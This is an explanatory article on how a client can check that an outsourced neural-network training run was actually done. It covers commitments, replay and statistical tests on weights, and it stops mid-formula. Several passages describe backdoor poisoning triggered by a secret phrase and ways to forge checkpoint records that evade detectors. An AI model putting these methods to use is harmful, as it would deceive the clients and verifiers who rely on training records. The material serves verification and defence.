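# Checking an Outsourced Neural-Network Training Run by Monitoring Its Weights

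## Outsourced training and the ways a provider can cut corners

In outsourced training, a client pays a provider to train a neural network on the provider's computers. The client supplies the data and settings and later receives the finished model, or sometimes only the right to use it. Because the client cannot see the training happen, it needs evidence to check whether the provider did the agreed work. One possible source is the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. Training changes the weights step by step, and the provider can save copies along the way.

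Organisations usually fine-tune an existing large model on their own data instead of training one from scratch. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how hardware prices push them to outsource this work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models customers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service alone in the hundreds of thousands. OpenAI is closing that service. Its *Deprecations* page lists a notice dated May 7, 2026, and a customer's forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes the terms, which let existing customers start new jobs only through January 6, 2027. Clients of other providers still have to decide whether to trust them with training.

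### What the provider agrees to compute

Suppose a client has 100,000 examples, such as customer questions with approved answers, and orders three epochs of fine-tuning on a named base model. An epoch is one full pass over the training data, so the provider must process 300,000 examples, counting repeats.

The provider's computers work through the examples in small groups called batches. For each batch they run the network and compute the loss, a single number for how far the network's answers fall from the wanted ones. Then they work out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little way against its slope. In the plain form that Dong, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *VeriDL*, write out, the rule is

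new weight = old weight − η × (average slope over the examples)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the client or provider sets beforehand. A weight of 0.500 with an average slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.498. One round of this is a training step. If the batch size in the example job is 100, an epoch takes 1,000 steps and the whole job takes 3,000.

Most large models are trained with a slightly more complex rule. The optimizer AdamW, for example, keeps a running average of each weight's past slopes and another of their squares, and uses both to decide how far to move the weight. These two extra numbers per weight make up the optimizer state. A run restarted from the weights alone will take a different next step from the original run. To allow exact re-running, a checkpoint must hold the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state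 of the random number generator.

Berghoff's *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), written at Germany's federal office for information security, treats training as a chain in which each step turns one network into the next. Once the parties have fixed the starting weights, the order of the data and every random choice, an honest run can produce only one final network, apart from small numerical differences between machines. A verifier (the client or somebody acting for the client) can therefore in principle check any step by recomputing it.

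### Ways to do less

Computing cost rises in proportion to the number of example passes, so the simplest way for a provider to save money is to do fewer of them. Jin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the client pays for 3 epochs over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained for 1 epoch on 50,000. The provider has done 50,000 example passes instead of 300,000, or one sixth of the work. At a batch size of 100, it has run 500 steps and billed for 3,000.

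Some under-training is less visible. Training software often splits a batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Su and colleagues tested a provider who computes only nine of every ten micro-batches, which cuts the work by a tenth without changing the number of steps. If the provider still covered all the data, the smaller batches would require more steps and save nothing. Su and colleagues also tested a provider who reuses a gradient from an earlier step, and one who computes in 16-bit arithmetic but stores the result as if it came from the 32-bit arithmetic in the contract.

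Under some contracts, the provider trains until the loss stops improving rather than for a fixed number of epochs. Dong and colleagues count a run as finished when the losses of two consecutive epochs differ by less than a small agreed amount, and they note that a server may stop earlier to cut costs. A software bug or a dropped network connection can also end a run early. Since the client gets an unfinished model either way, it may want to check even a provider it trusts.

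A provider can also copy the weights from another customer's job, as the "lazy" provider does in *VERITRAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023). The provider cuts off any surplus weights or, if there are too few for the new network, repeats the list until it is long enough. A client who tried the result on a few examples would probably notice. Model substitution is harder to spot because the client still gets a model that works. Jin and colleagues explain that the provider starts from a weaker base model than the agreed one, or switches partway through training to a smaller or distilled model (one that has learned to imitate a larger one).

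Finally, if a client asks for training records, the provider may find it worthwhile to fabricate them. Suppose the client wants to see the weights after each of 100 epochs. Zhang and colleagues describe a lazy provider that trains honestly for 10 epochs and makes up the weights for the other 90, either by drawing random values around the ones it already has or by fitting a curve to each weight's first ten values and extrapolating.

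The forms of cheating described so far save the provider money. A provider, or one employee acting alone, may instead want to plant behaviour in the model. Jin and colleagues imagine an insider who secretly adds training examples that make the model misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, then removes them after training. Such an attacker doesn't need to skip work and may do more than the contract requires. Ordinary tests are poor at revealing the result. Su and colleagues altered training runs so that ten chosen inputs would each get a chosen wrong answer. All ten did, while an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06% and that of Qwen3-4B, a language model, rose by 0.02 percentage points. Berghoff adds that any check on the training procedure can establish that the provider used the stated data, but will still pass if somebody had already poisoned that data.

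Recomputing part of a training run can expose either skipped work or sabotage. A provider has to skip much of the work to save a worthwhile amount of money, whereas a saboteur may need to make only a very small change. From here on, the main concern is the provider who wants to save money.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

The natural thing for a client to do is to try the model on examples it has kept back. This will catch a provider who did nothing. It is much weaker against one who did a third of the work, because the first epoch often brings most of the gain. In *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models*, a 2026 paper on making small models faster, *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026)

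A model that sorts European legal texts had an F1 score of 0.624 after one epoch, 0.647 after three and 0.655 after five, where 1 is perfect. A client who ordered three epochs but received the one-epoch model would have no reason for suspicion unless they knew that an honest run scores 0.647.

More training does not reliably give a better score. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks, with separate runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs. The loss on held-back examples was lowest at about two epochs and then climbed in every configuration, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Scores from an automatic judge of the task itself held steady or rose through eight epochs. General instruction-following got worse in about half the cases, and in one of them the score fell from 0.73 at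 two epochs to 0.34 at eight. A client who ordered eight epochs and secretly received two might well find that the model has a lower loss and follows instructions better than the one it ordered, even though it paid for four times the training it got.

Dropping data has a clearer effect on the model. When O'Neill and colleagues doubled the number of training examples from 5,000 to 10,000 and halved the number of passes, so that the model processed the same total, the loss on held-back data fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. A provider who uses half the client's data is therefore likely to deliver a measurably worse model. The client can measure the loss but does not know what it would have been with all the data.

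### Why the client cannot simply train again and compare

Zhang and colleagues point out that if the client repeated the training to check the provider's work, it would defeat the purpose of outsourcing. Even then, a mismatch in the final weights wouldn't prove that the provider had cut corners, because two honest runs with different random choices end at different weights.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured how large the mismatch can be by training 32 copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from random starting points. When two runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, their final weights were about 533 apart in straight-line distance. When two runs shared a seed and differed only in one row of text, in one batch of 256 at step 200 of 9,536, the distance was about 235, or 44% as large. Yet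 even the runs with different seeds computed nearly the same function.

Part of the explanation is that a network's internal units have no fixed order. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how two units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output. For example, one network might have a unit with incoming weight 3 followed by one with incoming weight 5, while another has the same units in reverse order, with their outgoing connections swapped to match. The two networks behave identically, but a weight-by-weight comparison shows a difference at both positions. Independently trained networks can settle on different orderings of thousands of units.

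A client who repeats a fine-tuning job will probably end up closer to the provider's weights than one who repeats training from scratch, because both fine-tuning runs start from the same base model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single weight early in training was enough to make two otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. They also found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, though their stability varied considerably between tasks. The client would still not know how close the two sets of weights must be to count as a match.

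The comparison works if the verifier removes the randomness. Speck and Shepard's paired runs had bit-for-bit identical weights until the replaced row came in, and matching fingerprints confirmed this across two machines. A verifier can therefore start from one of the provider's own checkpoints, with the same batches and random state, and recompute the few steps up to the next checkpoint. These steps are called a segment, and recomputing them for comparison is called a replay. The verifier needs a reliable record of the training run but doesn't have to repeat the whole run.

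### Fixing the record before anyone checks it

The provider holds the record and could alter a checkpoint after learning that the verifier plans to inspect it. A commitment prevents this. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string called its fingerprint. There is no known practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint for a file of any size.

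Suppose the provider has saved four checkpoints, A, B, C and D. It hashes each one to get the fingerprints a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get p, c and d together to get q, and p and q together to get r. The provider sends r, called the Merkle root, to the client when training ends. Later the verifier asks to see C, and the provider sends C, d and p. The verifier hashes C to get c, hashes c and d together to get q, hashes p and q together, and checks whether the result equals r. If the provider has changed even one digit of C since it sent the root, the result will differ. With 1,024 checkpoints, the provider has to send only ten hashes along with the requested checkpoint.

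In Su and colleagues' protocol, the provider posts its roots before the segments to be checked are chosen at random. The choice depends partly on a value that becomes public only after the roots are posted, so the provider cannot prepare just the segments that the verifier will open. Berghoff also requires the provider to sign the root so that nobody else can replace it. Jin and colleagues guard against a weaker starting model by having the provider publish the fingerprint of its base model before any fine-tuning contract exists.

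A provider can fingerprint invented weights as easily as real ones. Once it has done so, it can't change its claim without detection, but the verifier still has to check whether the claim is true. AFTUNE, Jin and colleagues' prototype for large models, therefore checks the fingerprints first and then recomputes a sample of the work.

### What a verifier can examine

One option is to examine only the returned model. Its size, its outputs and its resemblance to the agreed base model can help detect substitution. They are much less useful for checking the number of epochs, for the reasons above.

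Replay directly tests whether the claimed training steps, run on the claimed data, turned one checkpoint into the next, but only for the segments the verifier replays. The verifier needs checkpoints that include optimizer state, access to the training data for the chosen steps, suitable hardware, and a tolerance, which is the largest difference the verifier will attribute to numerical noise.

The verifier can also check whether the numbers the provider reports, such as the weights or the loss after each epoch, look like the result of real training. This avoids recomputing the client's job, but the verifier usually has to do some reference runs of its own to learn what real training looks like. A provider that fabricates a record will also design it to pass this check.

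## Statistical tests on weights reported after every epoch

VERITRAIN, which Zhang and colleagues published online in April 2023, is the most direct attempt to judge a training run from its weights alone. The provider hands over the weights it saved after each epoch, and a program checks whether they changed from one epoch to the next as they do in honest training, without recomputing any of the client's job. The system targets lazy providers, who skip epochs and make up the missing weights.

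### Where the check runs

The verifier is a program on the provider's machine. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of the processor that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. Zhang and colleagues used Intel's version, SGX. After training, the provider gives the program the weights, the type of model, the task and the number of epochs. The program tests the weights, signs a report, and sends it to the client along with the final model. The client can supply a fresh random number for each job, which the report must include, so the provider can't resend an old favourable report.

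The design hides each epoch's weights from the client, who might use them to infer settings the provider considers trade secrets, such as the batch size. The protected hardware guarantees only that the tests run as written. Training happens outside it, so the provider can submit invented weights, and the client's protection depends on how well the tests detect them.

### How weights usually change over a run

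VERITRAIN works with changes in the weights because the weights themselves depend more on their random starting values. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the values of one weight after each epoch, the changes are

dₜ = wₜ₊₁ − wₜ

If a weight is reported as 0.500, 0.530, 0.548 and 0.559 after four successive epochs, its changes are 0.030, 0.018 and 0.011. A run of 100 epochs gives 99 changes for every weight. The changes are usually large in the first few epochs and shrink as training goes on.

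Many weights hardly change during training. *Introspection* (2017) found this for most of the weights in small image-recognition networks. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (2020) reports an experiment in which the starting weights of a large network carried a mark in the shape of a letter, and the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 epochs.

*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) found that, in small networks, the total distance each weight travelled was proportional to how far it ended from its starting value. No weight travelled a long way only to end up near its start, as an aimlessly drifting weight would. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) instead followed whole networks along their few main directions of movement and found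 paths that looked like a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured how far the weights moved in one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. With its optimizer, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If successive steps were independent, D steps would move it by about η√D. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the actual movement was 0.65 times that distance early in training and 0.30 times late in training. The learning rate was constant, so the slowdown came from successive steps increasingly cancelling each other.

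A verifier can test for these patterns, since a record whose late changes are as large as its early ones would be suspicious, but a forger could also copy them.

### The autoencoder test

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. VERITRAIN's takes the changes of all the weights in one epoch, reduces that list to 256 numbers, then to 64 and then to 16, and expands it back to full length. The verifier trains it on changes from honest reference runs. Because everything has to pass through 16 numbers, the autoencoder should rebuild changes like those in the reference runs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error for one epoch is

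error = Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

where xⱼ is the reported change of weight j and x′ⱼ is the rebuilt one. Suppose a network has three weights with changes 0.010, −0.004 and 0.002, and the autoencoder returns 0.009, −0.003 and 0.002. The error is 0.000002. If the provider invents changes of 0.040, 0.035 and −0.050, and the autoencoder returns the more typical 0.012, −0.005 and 0.003, the error is about 0.0052, or 2,600 times as large.

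A single autoencoder would have to handle both the large early changes and the small late ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the run into groups of epochs and train one autoencoder for each. They choose the boundaries by change-point detection, which looks for abrupt shifts in a series. Their method, binary segmentation, finds the best single place to cut the series and then repeats the search within the pieces. In their example with 100 epochs, the four groups cover changes 1–5, 6–10, 11–45 and 46–99. The verifier averages the errors within each group and rejects the run if any average exceeds that group's threshold.

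Averaging can hide small cheats. If the provider invents five of the 54 changes in the example's last group, and each has ten times the honest error, the group's average is (49 × 1 + 5 × 10) / 54, or about 1.8 times the honest average. A threshold loose enough to allow for ordinary variation between runs might not catch that. However, the provider would save only about 5% of the work, and the verifier can make this kind of cheating harder by using more groups.

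### The stationarity test

The second test targets a provider who trains for ten epochs and extrapolates the rest. The provider fits an exponential, w = a·exp(−b·t) + c, to each weight, or a straight line if no exponential fits. The resulting weight changes are so similar to those from real training that they can get past the autoencoder, but they are smooth, while weights in real training fluctuate from epoch to epoch.

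To capture this, VERITRAIN runs the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, a standard tool of time-series analysis, on each weight's changes. The test fits a regression, which *Comparison of different Artificial Neural Networks for Bitcoin price forecasting* (2024) writes out in general form. Applied to the changes dₜ, it reads

dₜ − dₜ₋₁ = α + βt + γdₜ₋₁ + δ₁(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ₋₂) + … + δₚ(dₜ₋ₚ − dₜ₋ₚ₋₁) + εₜ

Here α is a constant, βt is a steady trend, the δ terms account for short-lived after-effects, and εₜ is random noise. If γ is zero, the series has a unit root, meaning that nothing pulls it back after a shock. If γ is negative, a value above the usual level tends to be followed by a fall.

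The test divides the estimate of γ by its standard error. A strongly negative result is evidence against a unit root, and the p-value is roughly the chance of a result that negative if there were a unit root. Zhang and colleagues treat a series with a p-value below 0.05 as stationary, meaning that properties such as its mean and variance stay the same over time. They used the Python library statsmodels, whose version of the test leaves out the trend by default and picks the number of δ terms automatically, up to about 12 for a series of 99 values.

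On a fitted curve with b = 0.1, each change is exp(−0.1), or 0.905, times the one before it, so the changes might run 0.0100, 0.00905, 0.00819 and so on. Every difference dₜ − dₜ₋₁ is then −0.095 times dₜ₋₁. The regression gives γ = −0.095 with no noise, so the standard error is close to zero and the test statistic is a very large negative number. The ten real epochs at the start add some noise, but about 90 of the 99 changes follow the formula. In the example Zhang and colleagues plot, most p-values of the fabricated record are close to zero, while those of the honest one are spread between 0 and 1.

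One p-value says little, so the verifier compares whole distributions. It sorts the p-values of all the weights into a histogram and does the same for its own reference run. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two histograms u and v is

distance = √( ½ KL(u, r) + ½ KL(v, r) )

where r is the average of u and v, and KL(u, r) is the sum of uᵢ × ln(uᵢ / rᵢ) over the bars of the histogram. The distance is zero for identical histograms. In the version from SciPy, the Python library that VERITRAIN uses for this step, it is about 0.83 when the histograms do not overlap at all.

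Suppose the histograms have only two bars, one for p-values below 0.05 and one for the rest, and that 40% of the weights have p-values below 0.05 in the reference run, against 50% in an honest run by the provider. The average r is then (0.45, 0.55), both KL terms are about 0.005, and the distance is 0.07. In a fabricated run, 90% of the weights might have p-values below 0.05. Then r is (0.65, 0.35), the KL terms are 0.129 and 0.168, and the distance is 0.39. With a threshold of 0.2, the verifier would accept the honest run and reject the fabricated one. VERITRAIN rejects a record that fails either this test or the autoencoder test.

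### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested four combinations of model and dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images in ten classes, and 20,000 face photographs from UTKFace, labelled by gender. They trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on each dataset. They also added new layers to two larger pretrained networks, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and VGGFace for UTKFace, and trained only those layers.

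For each combination they made ten runs of 100 epochs. They then split each dataset into halves A and B and made ten more runs on each half, so that the verifier's reference runs could use A while the honest provider used B. The second setting is a better test of how the autoencoder performs on an honest provider's run, because in the first they measured its error on the same weight changes they had trained it on, which is bound to understate the error.

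They then fabricated records as a lazy provider would. For the copied weights, they passed off weights from LeNet5 trained on CIFAR-10 as weights from LeNet5 trained on faces. For the random values, they drew each weight's last 90 values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of its first ten. The fitted curves started from the same ten epochs.

The autoencoder's error on copied weights was at least ten times its error on honest runs in the first two groups of epochs. Its error on random values was higher than on honest runs in every group for three of the four combinations of model and dataset. For the fourth, LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, the error was higher only in the last two groups, because the provider had really trained the model for the ten epochs in the first two.

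The stationarity test distinguished the fitted curves from honest runs. The curves were at least three times as far from the reference in all four combinations of model and dataset, and about ten times as far for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Using different halves of the data changed the distance for honest runs only slightly, except for LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, where it roughly doubled.

A client's data will often differ from the verifier's by more than a random split. To test such a case, Zhang and colleagues used Instagram check-ins from 16,028 places in Los Angeles and 9,632 in London. A small network predicted each place's type, such as restaurant, from its number of check-ins in each hour of the day. The verifier's reference runs used the Los Angeles data, and the honest provider's runs used the London data. The London runs were 0.105 from the reference on average, compared with 0.101 and 0.102 for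 honest runs within Los Angeles and 0.256 for fitted curves. In the later epochs, where the random values began, the autoencoder's error on those values was at least ten times its error on any honest run, including the London runs.

When Zhang and colleagues deliberately adjusted fabricated updates to lower the autoencoder's error, the updates passed that test but not the stationarity test.

### Testing a sample of the weights

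Running a separate regression for every weight takes time, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the LeNet5 experiment on CIFAR-10 with only 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the weights. Honest distances shrank as the sample grew and stayed below 0.078 at every size, while those of fitted curves were never lower than 0.254. The autoencoder still separated random values from honest training in the last two groups.

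A small sample of the weights can be enough because the test only needs a good estimate of a histogram. The LeNet5 in the experiment had roughly 80,000 trainable weights, so a 5% sample still gives about 4,000 p-values. If 40% of all weights have a p-value in a certain range, the share in such a sample will typically be off by less than one percentage point. The accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of weights sampled, so a sample of the same size could in principle serve for a much larger network. Sampling works here because the fabrication affects nearly every weight. A small sample could easily miss tampering with only a few weights, and this experiment was not designed to measure how likely a random sample is to catch it.

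Inside the protected hardware, the stationarity computation took 194 seconds for all the weights, 12 seconds for 20% of them and 4 seconds for 10%. Setting up the protected area added about 30 seconds in each case. Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but it appears to be slightly less than quadratic, since five times as many weights took about 16 times as long. Each weight gets its own regression, so the time should grow in proportion to the number of weights, and the excess may come from how the program was written.

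When run on all the weights, the stationarity test took about 240 seconds in total and the autoencoder about 165. The two can run in parallel, so Zhang and colleagues count a check as taking 240 seconds. For the two combinations built on pre-trained networks, GPU training plus the check took less than 2.5% of the time that training on a desktop processor would have taken. They concede that for the smallest jobs, the client may be better off training the model locally. These figures leave out the time needed for the reference runs and for training the autoencoders.

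### What the two tests really detect

A stationary series can be completely random, so Zhang and colleagues are wrong in general when they explain the stationarity test by saying that a stationary series lacks randomness and so probably didn't come from real training. Independent random draws form a stationary series, and Trapletti's *Augmented Dickey–Fuller Test*, the documentation of the R version of the test, uses 1,000 of them as its example of a series with no unit root. statsmodels' *Stationarity and detrending (ADF/KPSS)* gives an example with real data, yearly sunspot activity from 1700 to 2008. The p-value is 0.053 for the series itself and about 10⁻²⁷ for the changes from year to year, even though those changes are still irregular.

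The random-values forgery should give the same result. From the eleventh epoch on, each weight is an independent draw around a fixed mean, so a high value is usually followed by a lower one. The regression will find a strong pull back toward the mean and return a tiny p-value. A tiny p-value can therefore come from a smooth curve or from noise, and the label "stationary" does not distinguish them.

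The test is still useful because the verifier compares the provider's p-values with those of an honest reference run to see whether they are distributed alike, which is a sensible check whatever the p-values mean. The comparison also helps with a known technical weakness. *CADF tests with R* warns that the Dickey-Fuller test can reject a unit root at the wrong rate when a series has a strong tendency to reverse its last random shock. Weight changes may well have this tendency, because a weight that jumps above its general path during one epoch will probably drop back during the next. The p-values might then be inaccurate as probabilities, but they would be inaccurate in the same way for the reference run.

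The stationarity test compares one statistical property of two runs, and many things other than honest training could have that property. The histogram doesn't record which weight had which p-value. If a provider shuffled the histories in an honest record among the weights, so that weight 1 got the history of weight 500 and so on, the distance would be exactly the same, although the network would be useless. A record copied from a different job could also pass, since it comes from real training. Only the autoencoder could detect such records.

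It is less clear what the autoencoder detects. Because independently trained networks can order their units differently, the change in weight 500 in one run may be of very little use for predicting the change in weight 500 in another. If so, the autoencoder can't predict individual changes in a new run and will tend to return values near zero. Its error would then be close to the sum of the squared changes, and the test would mostly measure how large the changes are.

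A test of only the size of the weight changes would catch the random-values forgery. Suppose a weight's first ten values have a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two independent draws with that spread has a standard deviation of 0.042. If an honest change late in training is typically 0.002, the forged changes are about 20 times larger than honest ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well a simple limit on the size of the changes would have done, so it is hard to know how much the autoencoder adds.

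They do consider a smarter provider who estimates the spread from the later of its real epochs, where the changes are smaller, and suggest using more groups in response. More groups would help only if the invented changes are still the wrong size, or otherwise unusual, in at least one group. They also did not test a forgery that uses a random walk whose steps shrink at the rate seen in the first ten epochs. It would take little compute to generate, and it would have both the fluctuations that fitted curves lack and the decline that the random values lack. The verifier might still catch it, but the published results give no reason to be confident. In other experiments, reported in *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) found that none of their statistical detectors could tell fabricated records from honest ones.

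### Whether a threshold carries over

Zhang and colleagues used LeNet5 on the face photographs to show how a verifier might choose its thresholds. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.40 on the Jensen-Shannon distance perfectly separated honest records from fitted curves. For the autoencoder, a threshold between 0.005 and 0.030 did the same in the first group of epochs. In the other three groups, every threshold either rejected some honest runs or accepted some fabricated ones. An honest provider has to pass all of the groups, so wrong rejections can add up. Zhang and colleagues report results for each test separately and give no error rate for the combined verdict.

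Some thresholds between 0.10 and 0.40 fail on the other datasets. On the Instagram data, a threshold of 0.10 would reject the average honest run, which had a distance of 0.101 to 0.105, and a threshold of 0.40 would accept the average fitted-curve record, which had a distance of 0.256. A threshold of about 0.18 would lie between the honest and fabricated averages in every case for which Zhang and colleagues give figures. But a verifier who had seen only the face data would have no reason to prefer 0.18 to 0.35, and averages don't show how far the most extreme honest run strays.

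There were also few runs, and the thresholds were tested on the same runs used to find them. If a check wrongly rejected 26% of honest runs, ten honest runs would still all pass about one time in twenty, so ten passes cannot rule out a fairly high false rejection rate. Nguyen and colleagues set thresholds for their own statistical test to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. With a fresh reference run, the test rejected 5.2 to 9.6% of honest runs, depending on the type of network.

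Thresholds may also not carry over between two programs meant to compute the same thing. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy with Python code, then rewrote the stationarity test in R for the protected hardware and measured its speed. According to Trapletti, the R version of the Dickey-Fuller test includes a trend term that the Python version omits by default, and it uses four δ terms for 99 values. A user of the R package that computes the Jensen-Shannon distance reported on GitHub that the package returns the value before the square root. If so, a threshold of 0.20 in Python would correspond to 0.04 in R. Neither difference matters if the verifier uses one program for everything, including its reference runs and thresholds, but the accuracy measured with the Python code may not apply to the R prototype.

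### What the verifier needs, and how far the design scales

VERITRAIN needs a separate pair of tests for each combination of model and dataset. Both tests use reference runs with as many epochs as the client ordered, so a verifier who checks a single job must train for at least as many epochs as the provider, using the verifier's own data. The design makes economic sense only for a verifier who can reuse the same reference runs for many similar jobs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work well when the verifier doesn't know what kind of data the client has.

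The reference runs may also need the same settings as the provider's run. All the image classifiers in the experiments used the same optimizer, a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 64. The provider does not send its settings to the verifier, and one reason for putting the verifier in protected hardware was to let the provider keep them secret. An honest provider who chose a different learning rate would probably produce weight changes of a different size, and it is unknown whether that run would pass.

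Tolerance for different data may also let a provider skip some of the client's data. Honest runs on the London dataset passed as normal, though it had only 60% as many examples as the Los Angeles one. A provider who ran all 100 epochs on 60% of the client's data would quite possibly pass too, saving 40% of the cost. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the number of epochs and did not test this. They also don't count it as cheating if a provider sends an existing genuine run of the same model on the same task. They compare this to the legitimate reuse of a trained model, though a client who paid for training on its own data might disagree.

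The experiments also involved few trainable weights. In the VGGFace combination, the provider trained only 8,193 weights. The other three image combinations had about ten times as many, and the Instagram network had about 2,500. The first layer of the autoencoder needs 256 connections for every weight it examines, or about 20 million for a network with 80,000 trainable weights and about a trillion for a language model with 4 billion. For a model that large, a verifier would have to examine a sample of the weights. The sampling experiment gives some hope that this would work, but it used a network with about 80,000 weights, all trained from scratch.

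The number of epochs is an even more basic obstacle. A client who orders three epochs of fine-tuning would get three sets of weights and only two changes per weight, which is too few for the Dickey-Fuller regression. The provider could save the weights more often. Saving every 30 steps in a 3,000-step job would give 100 sets of weights and 99 changes. But each change would then reflect 30 batches instead of a full pass over the data, and the record for a model with 4 billion 16-bit weights would take up 800 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues tested only weights saved once per epoch in runs of 100 epochs.

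## Summary statistics of a run, and why invented records can pass them

VERITRAIN analyzes the history of each weight, which takes a lot of compute for large models. A verifier can instead reduce each checkpoint or training step to a few numbers and look for unusual values. These checks take little enough compute to cover a whole run. How well they catch a provider who skipped work depends mostly on whether the verifier computes the numbers itself or takes them from the provider.

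### How far the weights moved between snapshots

*Ensuring Trustworthy Neural Network Training via Blockchain* (Navarro, Standing and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of computers that jointly check trained models. A provider submits snapshots of the weights, taken at roughly equal intervals during training. The verifiers retrain a few of the intervals, choosing those in which the weights changed unusually much. This choice assumes that tampering shifts the weights abruptly, while ordinary training moves them gradually.

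Navarro and colleagues tried four ways of measuring the change. If vᵢ is the value of weight i in one snapshot and wᵢ its value in the next, the measures are

absolute change = Σ |wᵢ − vᵢ|

Euclidean distance = √( Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)² )

percent change = 100 × Σ |wᵢ − vᵢ| / Σ |vᵢ|

cosine distance = 1 − Σ vᵢwᵢ / ( √(Σ vᵢ²) × √(Σ wᵢ²) )

Suppose a network's three weights change from 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 to 0.53, −0.24 and 0.10. The absolute change is 0.07, the Euclidean distance is 0.05 and the percent change is 8.75%. The cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two lists of weights, is about 0.001.

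For the test, they trained small feed-forward networks, in which each layer passes its output to the next. In some intervals they poisoned the training data by adding a backdoor pattern paired with the label of a target class. They checked which intervals each measure flagged. Precision is the share of flagged intervals that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned intervals that the measure flagged. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

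| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Percent change | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Cosine distance | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Navarro and colleagues do not give the number of poisoned intervals, but every figure in the table fits a total of six or a multiple of six. If there were six, absolute change found all of them with one false alarm, percent change found all of them with two, and Euclidean distance found four with one false alarm. The ranking of these three measures, the best in the table, would then rest on very few cases. Cosine distance did badly whatever the total, perhaps because the weights as a whole barely change direction between snapshots.

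The experiment also tested only poisoned intervals, which are the wrong kind of cheating for a client worried about skipped work. A poisoned interval contains full training plus a disturbance, so the weights move more than usual. A provider who skips an interval has to invent the next snapshot and can choose how far the weights move. Navarro and colleagues suggest that an unusual change might also reveal training that never took place, but they did not test this. A forger who knows the rule could give every invented interval an average amount of movement, and the verifiers would end up retraining the genuine ones.

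### Testing a checkpoint against the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, carried out a forgery of this kind on a language model. They wanted a developer to be able to convince an outsider of which data went into a model by handing over the data in the order used, the training code and the checkpoints. Their main test model was GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, with 18 checkpoints saved.

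In a simple forgery, the provider reports the early checkpoints of one run followed by the late checkpoints of another. The Euclidean distance between consecutive checkpoints then jumps where the two runs meet. To hide the jump, the forger can report mixtures, such as 80% of the early checkpoint and 20% of the final one, then 60% and 40%, and so on. Choi and colleagues did this from the fifth checkpoint onward, choosing the mixtures so that the loss on held-out text also followed a believable curve. The invented checkpoints take almost no computation to produce. A provider who trained for one epoch instead of three might use the same method to spread one epoch's weight changes over three epochs' worth of checkpoints.

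To catch such forgeries, they used the fact that a model fits the examples it has just trained on slightly better than new ones. They define the memorisation of an example d at a checkpoint W as

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-back examples at W − loss on d at W

If the average held-back loss is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.15, the memorisation is 0.05. The test looks mainly at the jump in memorisation from one checkpoint to the next:

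jump(d, i) = memorisation(d, Wᵢ) − memorisation(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

In an honest GPT-2 run, average memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded. The same pattern appeared in a two-epoch GPT-2 run and in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The pattern disappeared when Choi and colleagues compared the checkpoints with a random data order. It was also missing from the mixed checkpoints, and they needed only 1% of the data to see that.

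The verifier can use this to test the claimed data order. It samples examples from the data claimed for a segment and counts how many have a jump above the median for training examples in general. If the claimed data had nothing to do with the segment, about half would be above the median. With 100 sampled examples, a count of 65 or more would happen by chance about once in 600 tries.

### Estimating how much data the provider skipped

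A related calculation puts an upper limit on the share of a segment's data that the provider left out. The verifier first measures the jumps of held-back examples, which the model has never trained on, and notes the value that marks off the lowest tenth. It then finds what share of the segment's claimed examples fall below that value. The estimate is

λ = share of the segment's examples below the mark / share of held-back examples below the mark

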